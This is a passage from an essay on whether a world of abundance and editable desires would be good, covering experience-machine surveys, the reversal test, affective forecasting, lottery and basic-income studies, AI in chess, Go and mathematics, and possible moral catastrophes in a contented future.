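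| One-person machine | 140 people online | 58% |
| One-person machine, loved ones all in their own | 101 people online | 32% |

De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one. Bostrom and Ord (2006) give an example from California in *The Reversal Test*. Among electricity customers with a reliable supply, about 60% preferred what they had, and under 6% would have switched to a cheaper but much less reliable service. Among customers with the unreliable service, 58% preferred to keep it, and under 6% wanted the more reliable one.

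The 84% who refused to enter Nozick's machine are best compared with the 54% who chose to leave a machine when told nothing about their real lives. The 13% who chose to leave for a life in prison are a less fair comparison, because people have other reasons to avoid prison. If status quo bias is equally strong in both directions, about 69% of people would choose reality without it, and the bias shifts the result by 15 points either way. De Brigard also told students that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. The same calculation then puts the bias at a little over 20 points. These are rough estimates, because the groups were small and came from different universities, and Nozick's scenario included pleasures that De Brigard's didn't mention.

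Weijers measured status quo bias more directly by changing the story one step at a time. The share choosing the machine rose by about 40 points between Nozick's version and the first Boris story. Removing distractions, such as worries that the machine might break down, accounted for 16 points, and asking about a stranger instead of oneself accounted for 12. Another 12 came from giving the stranger a life already divided between machine and reality, so that neither was the status quo. An earlier round with 217 students also found a 12-point gap for that last step. In 2018 Weijers tentatively put the role of status quo bias at 25%. On any of these figures, the bias explains at most about a third of the refusals.

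Some of it may not be bias. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that people who leave a machine also leave particular people and places, which it is rational to want to keep. The online results support him. Support for reality fell from 58% to 32% when everyone's loved ones had gone elsewhere, so much of the apparent attachment to reality is attachment to the people in it. Still, nearly a third would stay in a world without anyone they loved rather than enter a machine with enhanced copies of their loved ones.

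When Boris would be equally happy in either life, 73 of 81 people wanted him to choose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this result as badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Cosker-Rowland had anticipated this objection, noting that participants had to explain their choice and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Participants who didn't care should also have split about evenly. This is a fair defence, but the experiment doesn't measure how much people value reality, because when pleasure is equal, even a slight suspicion that reality matters is enough to decide the choice. Together, the two Boris experiments suggest that most people care about reality and that many would give it up for enough pleasure.

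Philosophical training doesn't seem to help much. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löhr found that among people who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of others had ignored part of the story or added something to it.

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that only 29% of respondents would enter the machine, but 53% would take a pill that improved their feelings without changing their perception of the world. The encyclopedia's objection that this is a different question is correct, but utopians would face this question more often. Bostrom's walker is in a real wood at a real sunrise, and only her feelings come from the technician. Surveys about tanks and electrodes therefore probably exaggerate how much people would resist well-designed bliss.

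In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still holds that bias and fear of risk may explain the reluctance, and points to people who find fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Weijers found that people who had often felt depressed in the past week were more willing to enter the machine, as were those interested in virtual reality. He warned that the pattern could be chance, because he had tested many traits at once. If the pattern is real, a clinic that lifted people's mood before offering them the machine would get more refusals than one that offered the machine first.

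### The case for leaving desires alone

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is the best-known argument against this kind of contentment. Its World State grows people in bottles, conditions them to love their station in life, and gives them a drug called soma when anything upsets them. It even has a treatment for people like Ines, a monthly Violent Passion Surrogate that floods everyone with adrenaline and has all the effects of fear and rage without any danger. John, known as the Savage, grew up outside this society reading Shakespeare. He tells one of its Controllers that he wants God, poetry, real danger and sin. The Controller replies that John is claiming the right to be unhappy, to grow old and ugly, and to have cancer, and John agrees that he is.

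John is most persuasive when he objects to what the State does to other people. It damages embryos so that they will grow up content with menial work, and they never agreed to this, whereas a utopian who edits her own desires at least has. John did not choose his standards, which came from Shakespeare and a harsh childhood, any more than the others chose their conditioning. He ends by whipping himself and then hanging himself, so his way of life is a poor argument for leaving desires alone. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley wrote that the book's worst defect was that it offered John only two choices, an insane utopia and a primitive life that was hardly saner.

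The political philosopher Michael Sandel made a more moderate argument in "The Case against Perfection" (2004). He thinks the trouble with enhancement is the drive for mastery behind it, which makes people lose their appreciation of life as a gift. He says parents especially need an "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William F. May. But cancer is unbidden too, and Sandel does not object to medicine, so he needs to distinguish healing from enhancing. It is hard to say which of the two relieving a widower's grief would be.

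Sandel's point about responsibility is stronger. As people gain control over what used to be left to chance, they become answerable for it. He observes that many parents of children with Down syndrome already feel that others blame them, because a prenatal test could have warned them. If people could switch off grief, a widower who still cried after a year would be choosing to cry, and his friends might lose patience with him. Having the option would make it harder for him to grieve, even if he never used it.

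Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, worried that drugs would separate feelings from the activities and events that make sense of them. People who overcome shyness by practice can understand how they are changing, whereas a drug changes them without that understanding. Somebody who takes a pill to feel cheerful at a funeral has failed to respond to a death. Kass also argued, in an essay against human cloning, that repugnance can express a wisdom people can't fully put into words. He admitted that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. Disgust may still be a reason to go slowly, but a technician could remove it before anyone found out whether the disgust was wise.

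*The Value of Sleeping* applies the case for restraint to a more modest enhancement, a pill that would provide all the health benefits of sleep while letting people stay awake. It argues for refusing the pill because there is beauty in the rituals of bedtime, intimacy in sleeping beside someone, and value in withdrawing from consciousness for a while. People who took the pill could still keep the rituals and lie down together, but they would lose the time away from consciousness. The argument appeals to goods that people already enjoy, which makes it more convincing than general praise of human limits, though an insomniac may not enjoy those goods and could disagree.

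### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord reply to critics of enhancement with a test for status quo bias. Their example is a safe way to raise human intelligence, and the argument goes like this:

1. A critic says that raising people's intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. Asked about lowering it, the critic says that this would be bad too.
3. So the critic must think that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it.
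4. Few of the possible levels can be peaks of this kind, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were.
5. The critic therefore has to explain why it is one. Without a good explanation, we should suspect status quo bias.

Critics can answer the test in several ways. Evolution might have settled on the best level, as it probably has for heart size. The change might cost too much or be too risky, or a very large one might replace the person it was supposed to benefit. Bostrom and Ord think none of these objections succeeds against greater intelligence. Against the evolutionary one, for example, they point out that our ancestors had to feed their brains when food was scarce, and we don't.

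"The Reversal Test" addresses the cost of changing with a thought experiment. A poison in the water is about to cause mild brain damage, and everyone takes a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they ever were. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this. If we would welcome the extra intelligence then, it is hard to see why we should refuse the therapy when there is no poison.

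The test works well for moods. Hardly anyone thinks the world would be better if everyone were slightly gloomier, so anyone who objects to making everyone slightly more cheerful needs to explain why. They might say that fear and sadness respond to real dangers and losses. That is a reason against constant bliss, but it doesn't show that the present average is exactly right.

The test is much weaker for values. A devoted mother will probably refuse to love her children a little less. She may also refuse to love them a little more, if her friends and her work would suffer. She thinks the present balance is right because she is using that balance to judge. Most of us would answer the same way about whatever we value, unless, like the unwilling addict, we already wished we valued something else. The same circle gives critics an explanation other than status quo bias for rejecting change in both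 directions, though it doesn't prove that their values are good.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, also argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlooked a way for critics to answer it. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less conclusive about very large changes. A plastic utopia would make such changes available to everyone, so the test supports the first few steps towards it much better than it supports the full transformation.

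### The heater that might refuse

*Deep Utopia* includes a story about a being that starts with no preferences, a cheap space heater. As Alexander's *Book Review* tells it, the richest man in the world leaves his whole fortune to a foundation for the heater's benefit. He found the people around him backbiting and ungracious, whereas the heater had improved his life. The trustees can't work out how to benefit something without preferences, so they attach an artificial intelligence to it. The heater learns to speak and becomes an international celebrity, Arena Magazine adds, and in time it is superintelligent and perhaps divine. At the end, a character asks what the trustees should have done if the heater had refused all this near the beginning and asked them to disconnect the AI.

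The heater couldn't have consented beforehand, because it couldn't want anything. It may be delighted afterwards, but so are Paul's vampires, and their delight doesn't show that the change was right. Children can't consent to their education either, and most of them are later glad of it, but a child already has a life that ignorance would spoil. A plain heater loses nothing by staying as it is, so the trustees had no duty to begin changing it.

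Once the heater can refuse, though, the trustees are dealing with a mind, and this mind wants to become a plain heater again, which would have no mind at all. Disconnecting the AI would be closer to helping a person die than to leaving an appliance alone. If the trustees keep improving the heater against its will, it may soon be grateful, but only because they have replaced the judgement that led it to refuse. They could also stop adding to it, leave it as clever as it is now, and ask again in a year.

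## What happens when people get what they wanted

Nobody has lived in a plastic utopia, but many people have come into money, stopped working, or seen a machine surpass them at what they did best. Psychologists and economists have followed some of them for years. Their results provide evidence about claims that philosophers mostly test by imagination, such as that people misjudge what will please them, or can't be content unless somebody needs them, though the results can't settle what makes a life good.

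### Predicting what will please us

Anyone who makes a wish is predicting that they will like the result. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, describe a common mistake in such predictions called the impact bias, in which people expect an event to affect their feelings more strongly and for longer than it does. They focus on the event and forget how much else will be going on. They also don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happened, especially if it is bad.

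*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared predicted and actual happiness at the University of Texas at Austin. Students who had never been through a breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and single students predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship. Assistant professors predicted their happiness after getting or failing to get tenure, a permanent post. Other students and former assistant professors, who had been through these events, rated their actual happiness on a scale from 1 to 7.

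| Event | Average prediction | Average report | People reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakup within the past two months | 3.89 | 5.42 | 36 |
| New relationship, up to six months | 5.79 | 5.91 | 57 |
| Failed to get tenure, 1–5 years ago | 3.42 | 4.71 | 7 |
| Failed to get tenure, 6–10 years ago | 4.97 | 5.23 | 13 |
| Got tenure, 1–5 years ago | 5.90 | 5.24 | 25 |
| Got tenure, 6–10 years ago | 5.65 | 5.82 | 22 |

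People greatly overestimated how unhappy bad events would make them, at least in the short run. They were nearly right about good events, except that the first years of tenure were less happy than candidates expected. The numbers are rough, because different people made the predictions and reported the outcomes, and only seven people had recently been denied tenure. Since the striking errors were about misfortune, they are weaker evidence about utopia, which mostly promises good events.

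Some good events do disappoint. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) reviews a study of kidney patients who expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100 within a year. Their quality of life rose by 15 points. Afterwards, they remembered their life before the transplant as much worse than they had rated it at the time, so the improvement seemed larger than it was.

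The same review includes a study of students waiting to be randomly assigned to dormitories. The dormitories differed more in their buildings than in their social life. The students expected the buildings to affect their happiness more, although they said when asked that social life mattered more. Someone choosing between utopias could easily make this mistake, because descriptions of utopia focus on what would be different.

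Psychologists dispute how large the impact bias is. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues suspected that part of it came from how researchers worded the question. Before and after the 2008 US presidential election, they surveyed 394 students who favoured one of the candidates. Students asked to predict how they would feel about the result were accurate, while those asked to predict how happy they would be in general overestimated its effect. But most people took the general question to mean how they would feel while thinking about the event, and clearer wording reduced the error. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine's team had left out contrary studies and miscoded others. Levine's team recoded the studies and found the same pattern.

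Even allowing for the dispute, people overestimate to some degree how happy they will be in general, and general happiness is what matters to someone choosing a whole life. A person may correctly predict that she will be delighted whenever she thinks about having no job, but overestimate how often she will think about it.

People may also underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, in *The end of history illusion* (2013), asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past decade or would change in the next. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. If that is right, someone who says "I would never want that" about a distant future is probably too confident.

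However, people may remember more change than occurred. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, avoided this problem by using a survey that questioned the same 2,390 American adults three times, about nine years apart. They looked only at life satisfaction. Younger people tended to expect too much improvement and older people too much decline, while average satisfaction hardly changed.

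Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that average satisfaction can stay about the same while each person's rises and falls, and found that people's satisfaction had changed more than those people had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, stood by their original reading.

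Harris and Busseri themselves found that 36% of people had predicted too little change in either direction, 26% had predicted too much, and 38% were about right. This modestly supports the claim by Quoidbach's team that people underestimate how much they will change. But people's answers vary a little from day to day, which inflates the actual change, measured between two surveys, more than the predicted change, measured between two answers on one form. The illusion may therefore be smaller than it looks. The 2013 evidence on values, which matter most to anyone who wants to live for a million years, still relies on memory.

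The freedom to change one's mind can also make people less satisfied with what they chose. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Gilbert and Ebert had photography students choose which of their prints to keep. The students expected that being able to swap later would make no difference to how much they liked the prints, but those who could swap liked theirs less. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), an overview, reports that earlier research consistently found less satisfaction and more regret after reversible decisions.

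In a plastic utopia people could reverse nearly everything, so they might never settle into any of it. But that would be a poor reason to make large choices final, because being stuck in the wrong life is much worse than liking a photograph a little less.

### Lottery winners

The most famous evidence that wealth doesn't make people happy comes from a 1978 study of 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery. The psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared them with 22 people from the same areas and 29 people whom accidents had paralysed. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0, the comparison group at 3.8 and the accident victims at 3.0. The winners therefore reported being happier than the accident victims, though people often cite the study as proof that the two groups end up equally happy.

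Brickman's study couldn't show much about the winners either. It found no clear difference in happiness, but it included so few winners that it could easily have missed a large one. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) converted Brickman's result into an effect per $100,000 won, with a margin of error. Scaled up to the average prize of about $1.2 million, the result is consistent with anything from a fall in happiness of 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) to a rise of 0.7.

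Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players who had won about $277 million in total. They compared players who had the same chances in a given draw but won different amounts, so that luck alone explained the difference in winnings. They published their analysis plan before seeing the answers. The survey went out 5 to 22 years after the draws, and the invitation didn't mention lotteries.

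An extra $100,000 in prize money, after tax, raised satisfaction with life by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This is a small effect. Other research suggests that shortening a daily commute by 25 to 40 minutes would do about as much. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, $1 million would add about 0.7 points. The gain lasted, and was if anything larger among people who had won at least 11 years earlier.

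The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as big as the effect on life satisfaction, and Lindqvist and colleagues couldn't rule out that they were zero. Most of the gain in life satisfaction seemed to come from winners being more satisfied with their finances. A winner who has paid off the mortgage may well judge that his life is going better and still feel much the same from day to day.

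These results count against the theory that people always return to their original level of well-being, and against the expectation that money will transform daily experience. But hardly any of these Swedes had reached even the third rung of Bostrom's ladder, where nobody has to work for a living. Spread over twenty years, $100,000 comes to about $6,000 a year. Winners worked only slightly less than before, and few of them resembled the idle rich heir of philosophical examples.

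### A thousand dollars a month

A regular payment is closer to what a rich society might give its citizens. In a 2016 post quoted by CBS News, before his company OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman wondered what such payments would do: "Do people sit around and play video games, or do they create new things?" He later backed a trial by the nonprofit OpenResearch. According to OpenResearch's *What would happen if we asked bigger questions?*, 1,000 Americans received $1,000 a month for three years, and a control group of 2,000 received $50.

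The economist Eva Vivalt and colleagues analysed the work data and found that recipients worked between one and two hours less a week, and spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. Workplace Insight's *If you offer people universal basic income, they work less* reports a larger drop of 2.8 hours for single parents. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. In the third year, recipients' households had an income of about $45,700 without the payments, compared with $51,000 in the control group. With the payments, they had about $6,100 more than the control group.

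Some recipients used the money to spend more time caring for their children. The 19th (2024) reports that one mother left her job to homeschool a child newly diagnosed with autism, and that others took more flexible jobs with lower pay. Luke Shaefer, who studies cash transfers at the University of Michigan, called the effects on employment modest. These effects are a poor guide to a world without work. The payments were $12,000 a year, which is too little to live on in most of the United States, and everyone knew when they would stop, so it would have been rash to give up a career for them.

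The Hill reports that recipients' physical health hardly changed in the American trial and that their stress returned after the first year. In a German trial that ended in 2024, 122 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years. They kept working about forty hours a week, like the control group, but were more satisfied with their lives. The German group was small and the American one poorer, so the difference in results may come from who took part. Neither trial supports the fear that a secure income makes most people give up, or the hope that it frees most of them to create.

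### Idleness, imposed and chosen

In 1930, the year Keynes published his essay on leisure, the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed permanently. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, when about three-quarters of its 478 families had no one employed. Library borrowing had fallen by about half since 1929, even though the villagers had far more time to read and the library had stopped charging for loans. Men drifted along the main street and stopped to talk every few minutes. When the researchers asked them to write down what they had done each hour, many could hardly remember anything between getting up and lunch.

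The women walked faster. They had lost their wages too, but they still had to feed and clothe their families, now with almost no money. Even so, many said they would go back to the factory if they could, and not only for the pay.

The people of Marienthal lost their income, the respect that came with a job, the timetable of the working day, and a shared purpose all at once. This makes the village an imperfect preview of life after work, though it is sometimes taken as one. The researchers found that money mattered a good deal. Families they classed as unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, while those they classed as apathetic had 19. A man who stopped going to the library may have had nothing to get up for, or he may have been hungry and had worn-out shoes.

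Later research helps to separate these losses. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) used a long-running German survey to follow people who were unemployed when they reached retirement. Retiring changed little about their days, since they had no job to leave, but they became substantially more satisfied with their lives. People who retired from a job showed little change in satisfaction. The most likely explanation is that the unemployed had felt they were failing to do what society expected of them, and that retirement ended that expectation.

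Knabe, Schöb and two colleagues had earlier asked employed and unemployed Germans to go through the previous day, activity by activity. The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives, but their days felt about as pleasant. They enjoyed similar activities less than employed people did, but they could spend working hours on things most people like better than work. This is almost the reverse of the complaint about utopia, that people would feel wonderful all day while their lives went badly. If shame causes most of the dissatisfaction, however, it should fade in a society where nobody is expected to have a job.

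The effect of retirement also depends on whether people choose it. Using the same German survey, Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein (2012) found that voluntary retirement made little difference to life satisfaction, because the gain in free time offset the loss of income. People who were forced to retire became less satisfied. In a study of Americans, Ayse Yemiscigil and colleagues (2021) found that retirement increased people's sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who had left jobs they disliked.

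This is encouraging about the end of paid work, but less so about people whose jobs disappear before they are ready to stop. Even if her income is safe, a forty-year-old whose profession is taken over by a machine loses her work involuntarily, as the factory workers in Marienthal did. How she fares may depend on whether her neighbours think of her as retired or unemployed.

### Chess, Go and mathematics after the machines

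IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on a phone can now beat anyone alive. People have kept playing chess anyway. The website Chess.com passed 200 million registered accounts in 2025, though many of them are idle. Chess programs don't account for all of those sign-ups, because the lockdowns of 2020 and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in a great many beginners.

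Computers might have spoiled competitive chess if players had allowed them everywhere. Correspondence chess gives opponents days for each move, and its international rules allow computers. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws. In face-to-face chess, using a computer is cheating, and players still make mistakes that decide games. This supports Bostrom's claim that games can supply purpose, as long as people agree to ban computers that play better than they do. The draws in correspondence chess also bear out Alexander's worry that a contest loses its interest once the contestants can follow a perfect adviser.

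Go players had less time to prepare. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, four games to one. Lee retired three years later, at 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He was also in a dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring.

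Other professional Go players studied the machine. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play barely improved for decades, then rose sharply after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had made before in the same position. So a superior machine needn't make people lazy or unoriginal, at least while they still compete with one another.

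The players' better moves aren't evidence that they were happier, or that Lee was wrong to react as he did. He had spent his life trying to be the best at Go, which casual players had never hoped to be, and after 2016 no human could be. If Lee is typical, the people who lose most when machines overtake us will be those whose purpose was to be at the forefront of their field, much as Lederman feared for himself.

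Mathematics is harder to protect from AI than chess, where players can start a new game every evening and leave the computer switched off. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. Mathematicians could agree to ignore such proofs, but they would know that the problems were no longer open.

What mathematicians lose when a machine finds the answer depends on what they wanted. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map, and some colleagues were unhappy with it. William Thurston, a Fields Medal winner, wrote in 1994 that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true, and that it reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". A mathematician who wanted to settle the question has lost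 the chance once a machine has done it, but one who wants to understand the answer still has plenty to do, and may get there sooner with the machine's help. It will take years to see how many students still choose mathematics, and which of these they want from it.

### Abundance that is universal, permanent and total

In 1968 the American researcher John B. Calhoun put four pairs of mice into a walled enclosure where they apparently had everything provided for them. It was about two and a half metres square, with unlimited food and water, plenty of nesting boxes, and no predators. Their numbers grew to about 2,200. Then mothers neglected their young, males fought or withdrew, breeding stopped, and the colony died out. Writers often retell this as a warning that abundance destroys a society.

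Calhoun's mice had plenty of food but no way to leave their enclosure. In the wild, young mice that can't find a place in a group move on. His couldn't, and he himself blamed the growing number of animals with no social role and nowhere to go. To test the effect of abundance, he would have needed a second colony with the same food and a way out. His experiment is about crowding and confinement, and a civilisation that could spread through space would have less reason than most to fear either.

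The human evidence is more relevant, but utopia would differ from it in ways that could make people better or worse off. A lottery winner becomes richer than her neighbours as well as richer than she was, and Lindqvist and colleagues couldn't tell which change pleased her. If it was mainly being richer than her neighbours, making everybody rich would bring much smaller gains. But shame also depends on comparison. In British surveys, the economist Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt people less where more of those around them were out of work too. So if everyone were rich and nobody had to work, people might gain less than lottery winners do, but also suffer less from not working than unemployed people do now.

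The closest thing to a universal and lasting income is a trial in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about 75 cents a day for twelve years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that after about two years people worked as much as before, though some had moved from wage labour to businesses of their own. This is good evidence against the idea that a promised income makes people idle. But it is little evidence of how people would behave if they could have anything they asked for, because these villagers were very poor and still had plenty to work for.

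The Swedish winners' satisfaction lasted for as long as 22 years. But someone in Vinge's future might live for thousands of years, and no survey can rule out boredom that sets in after 300.

The biggest gap in this evidence concerns usefulness, because everyone in these studies lived among people who needed them. The retired still had spouses to look after, the American mother had her son or daughter to teach, and even in Marienthal the women had dinner to cook. Retirement may do people so little harm partly because they are still needed outside their jobs. If so, deep redundancy would remove that protection, and people who could cope with losing their work might cope badly with no longer being needed at all. Or they might adapt to that too, as most people in these studies adapted to more than they expected.

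Surveys of this kind also measure only how people rate their own lives. Even if everyone in a future city answered ten out of ten, they could still be doing something terrible to somebody who was never surveyed.

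## Serious moral mistakes in a contented world

People can be content while doing terrible things to others. Two thousand years ago the Romans kept slaves and crucified people, yet they considered themselves civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice. The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, thinks we are in a similar position. Nearly every society in history did serious wrong on a large scale, and he suspects that many of the people responsible believed they were behaving well. It would be surprising if ours were the first society without such blind spots.

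His other argument applies even to a society a reader designed herself. Suppose she is 95% sure of each of 15 moral beliefs, for example that her country doesn't imprison far too many people and that it does enough for the world's poor. If the beliefs are independent, the chance that she is right about all of them is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%. She should think it more likely than not that she is badly wrong about at least one of them, though she couldn't say which.

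Always leaning to one side doesn't protect a person from serious moral mistakes. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has for decades allowed the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If moral worth depends on consciousness, and a pig has even a hundredth as much of it as a person, the slaughter of 100 million pigs a year may be the catastrophe instead. And if neither fetuses nor pigs matter, about a million women a year go through with unplanned pregnancies, often seriously disrupting their other plans, because their culture has taught them something false.

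### Common-sense utopia

Some moral disasters might end by themselves once everyone was rich. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) of Forethought, a group that studies the long-term future, ask what could still go wrong. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere. People there can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they have many cultures to choose from. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, and Earth is an unspoiled natural paradise. Animals and artificial minds suffer very little.

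Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the common-sense utopia with the best that humanity could achieve, rather than with the present. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A eutopia, or near-best future, has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. They think the common-sense utopia could easily fall far short of mostly great without its inhabitants noticing, although many people would guess that it meets that standard.

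Moorhouse and MacAskill call such a loss a moral catastrophe. They use the term for any great loss of value, whoever is to blame, whereas Evan Williams reserves it for serious wrongdoing in which many people share. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare eutopia to an uninhabited island that an expedition hopes to reach. Their essay is about the island's size and leaves aside whether future people would agree on the right values and steer towards it.

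### Four choices with no safe answer

The people of the common-sense utopia have to settle how many of them there should be, if only by never discussing it. On what philosophers call the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level counts against the total. Suppose that the same resources could support either of two populations, and that the critical level is 10. The numbers are invented:

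| | Small population | Large population |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 billion | 10 trillion |
| Wellbeing of each | 100 | 5 |
| Value on the total view | 10 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Value on the critical-level view | 9 trillion | −50 trillion |

If the total view is right, choosing the small population loses four-fifths of the available value, but if the critical-level view is right, choosing the large one is far worse than having nobody at all. Spending half the resources on each doesn't help much. This scores 30 trillion on the total view but about −20 trillion on the critical-level view, where the happy lives can't make up for so many lives below the critical level.

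The length of lives raises a similar problem. The same resources could support a few people for a million years each or far more people for a century each. If every extra century adds less value to a life than the one before, the total view favours the shorter lives. On a critical-level view, very short lives may never reach the critical level, however happy they are. Anyone who gets the endless life that Vinge imagined therefore takes a side in this dispute.

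Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a galaxy of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a future confined to the solar system. But a larger society needn't make its existing members better off, and people who never exist can't complain. So if the common-sense utopia is far too small, nobody in it has a reason to feel that anything is missing.

The same society may contain conscious computer programs, perhaps many more than humans. If people own these programs, as they own software today, the programs may live much worse lives than they could have, even if they hardly suffer. Owning a being with moral status may also be wrong in itself, even if it enjoys its work. If death is bad in itself, deleting such programs would be killing on an enormous scale.

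The obvious alternative, giving them full rights including the vote, is risky because programs can copy themselves. If a million digital voters doubled in number every month, they would outnumber a hundred billion humans in about a year and a half. They could then decide how everybody lived, and if human values have some special importance, almost everything worthwhile might be lost. A society could protect digital minds but refuse them the vote, though if they are our equals, this would repeat an old injustice. If they turn out not to be conscious, even protecting them would waste resources on things that can't benefit.

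The humans might never find out which mistake they had made. Owners would find it convenient to believe that their programs were just tools, and might train their AI advisers to agree. The programs might not object, since their makers could have designed them to love serving.

People also have to decide what counts as benefiting someone. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists disagreed about whether to remove Ines's wish for struggle, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the three groups mostly agree about how to help people today. All three theories support treating a child with malaria, because treatment relieves her pain, she wants it, and it lets her go back to her school and her friends. Money, education and health are useful for almost anything, and the things on objective lists are usually also pleasant.

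A civilisation that could design minds could supply one of these goods without the others. It might fill its computers with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow. If an objective-list theory is right, that future lacks almost everything of value. The civilisation might instead support people who study, make friends and write symphonies. If only experience matters, each of them uses resources that could have supported far more bliss. A desire theorist might approve of minds that wanted only what they already had, even if they felt and achieved very little.

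*No Easy Eutopia* suggests in a note why moral theories that agree so well about familiar cases could differ so much about others. Philosophers test theories against familiar cases, and a theory that gave bizarre advice there would not have become popular. So the surviving theories agree about those cases, much as very different curves can pass through the same few points. The formulas *x* and *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) both give 0, 1 and 2 when *x* is 0, 1 and 2, but when *x* is 10 the first gives 10 and the second gives 730. Scarcity has kept people close to the familiar cases, where their choice of theory hardly mattered.

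Finally, people will have to decide how to divide up space. The first wave of settlers might gain control of nearly everything humanity will ever reach, because settled star systems may be easy to defend. If the rule is first come, first served, most of it could go to the few people who were quickest and most willing to grab it. Equal shares sound fairer, but with about 10²² stars within reach, they would give each of a hundred billion people about 100 billion stars, roughly a galaxy. Many people have no use for a galaxy, and some would use theirs to do harm.

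People could also leave most of space alone as a permanent nature reserve. Some environmentalists, and people who think preventing suffering matters most, may see this as the only good outcome. But anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing people is better than bare rock would see it as a waste of almost all of space's potential value.

Some of these losses have victims, as when people mistreat digital minds, but nobody is worse off if people leave a galaxy empty. Some philosophers hold that failing to create happy people is no loss, and they could reasonably dismiss the charge that the common-sense utopia is too small. They would still have to worry about the mistreatment of digital minds and about whether existing people are getting what is really good for them.

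Moorhouse and MacAskill also list mistakes that sound much less dramatic. A liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. It might also be slightly impatient, and use up resources that could have done far more good later. Someone who cares 2% less about each successive year gives a joy a thousand years away less than two billionths of the weight of a joy today.

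### When one flaw spoils the rest

A single mistake can do this much damage if the value of a future is the product of several factors rather than their sum. Bostrom's dispute with Metz over pleasure and meaning depended on the same distinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a future full of happy, free clones, which might fall far short of the ideal because everyone is alike. They also describe a person who has excellent health, relationships and finances but severe depression. Without the depression, she would have one of the best lives anyone has today, but her wellbeing may be closer to the average.

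In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, a future's score is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average score is ½⁵, or about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others scores only about 0.034, while one that beats 99.9% of them scores about 0.48. They place a best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, where the score is about 0.64. A mostly-great future must score at least half that, or 0.32, and only about six in a thousand futures do.

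A future can also do badly when nearly everything in it goes well. Suppose its value is the product of ten factors, with nine at 0.9 and one at 0.1. The factors average 0.82, but their product is about 0.04. If all ten were at 0.82, the product would be about 0.14, more than three times as high. Raising the one bad factor to 0.9 would make the future nine times as valuable, but the people living in it might see only the nine things that were going well.

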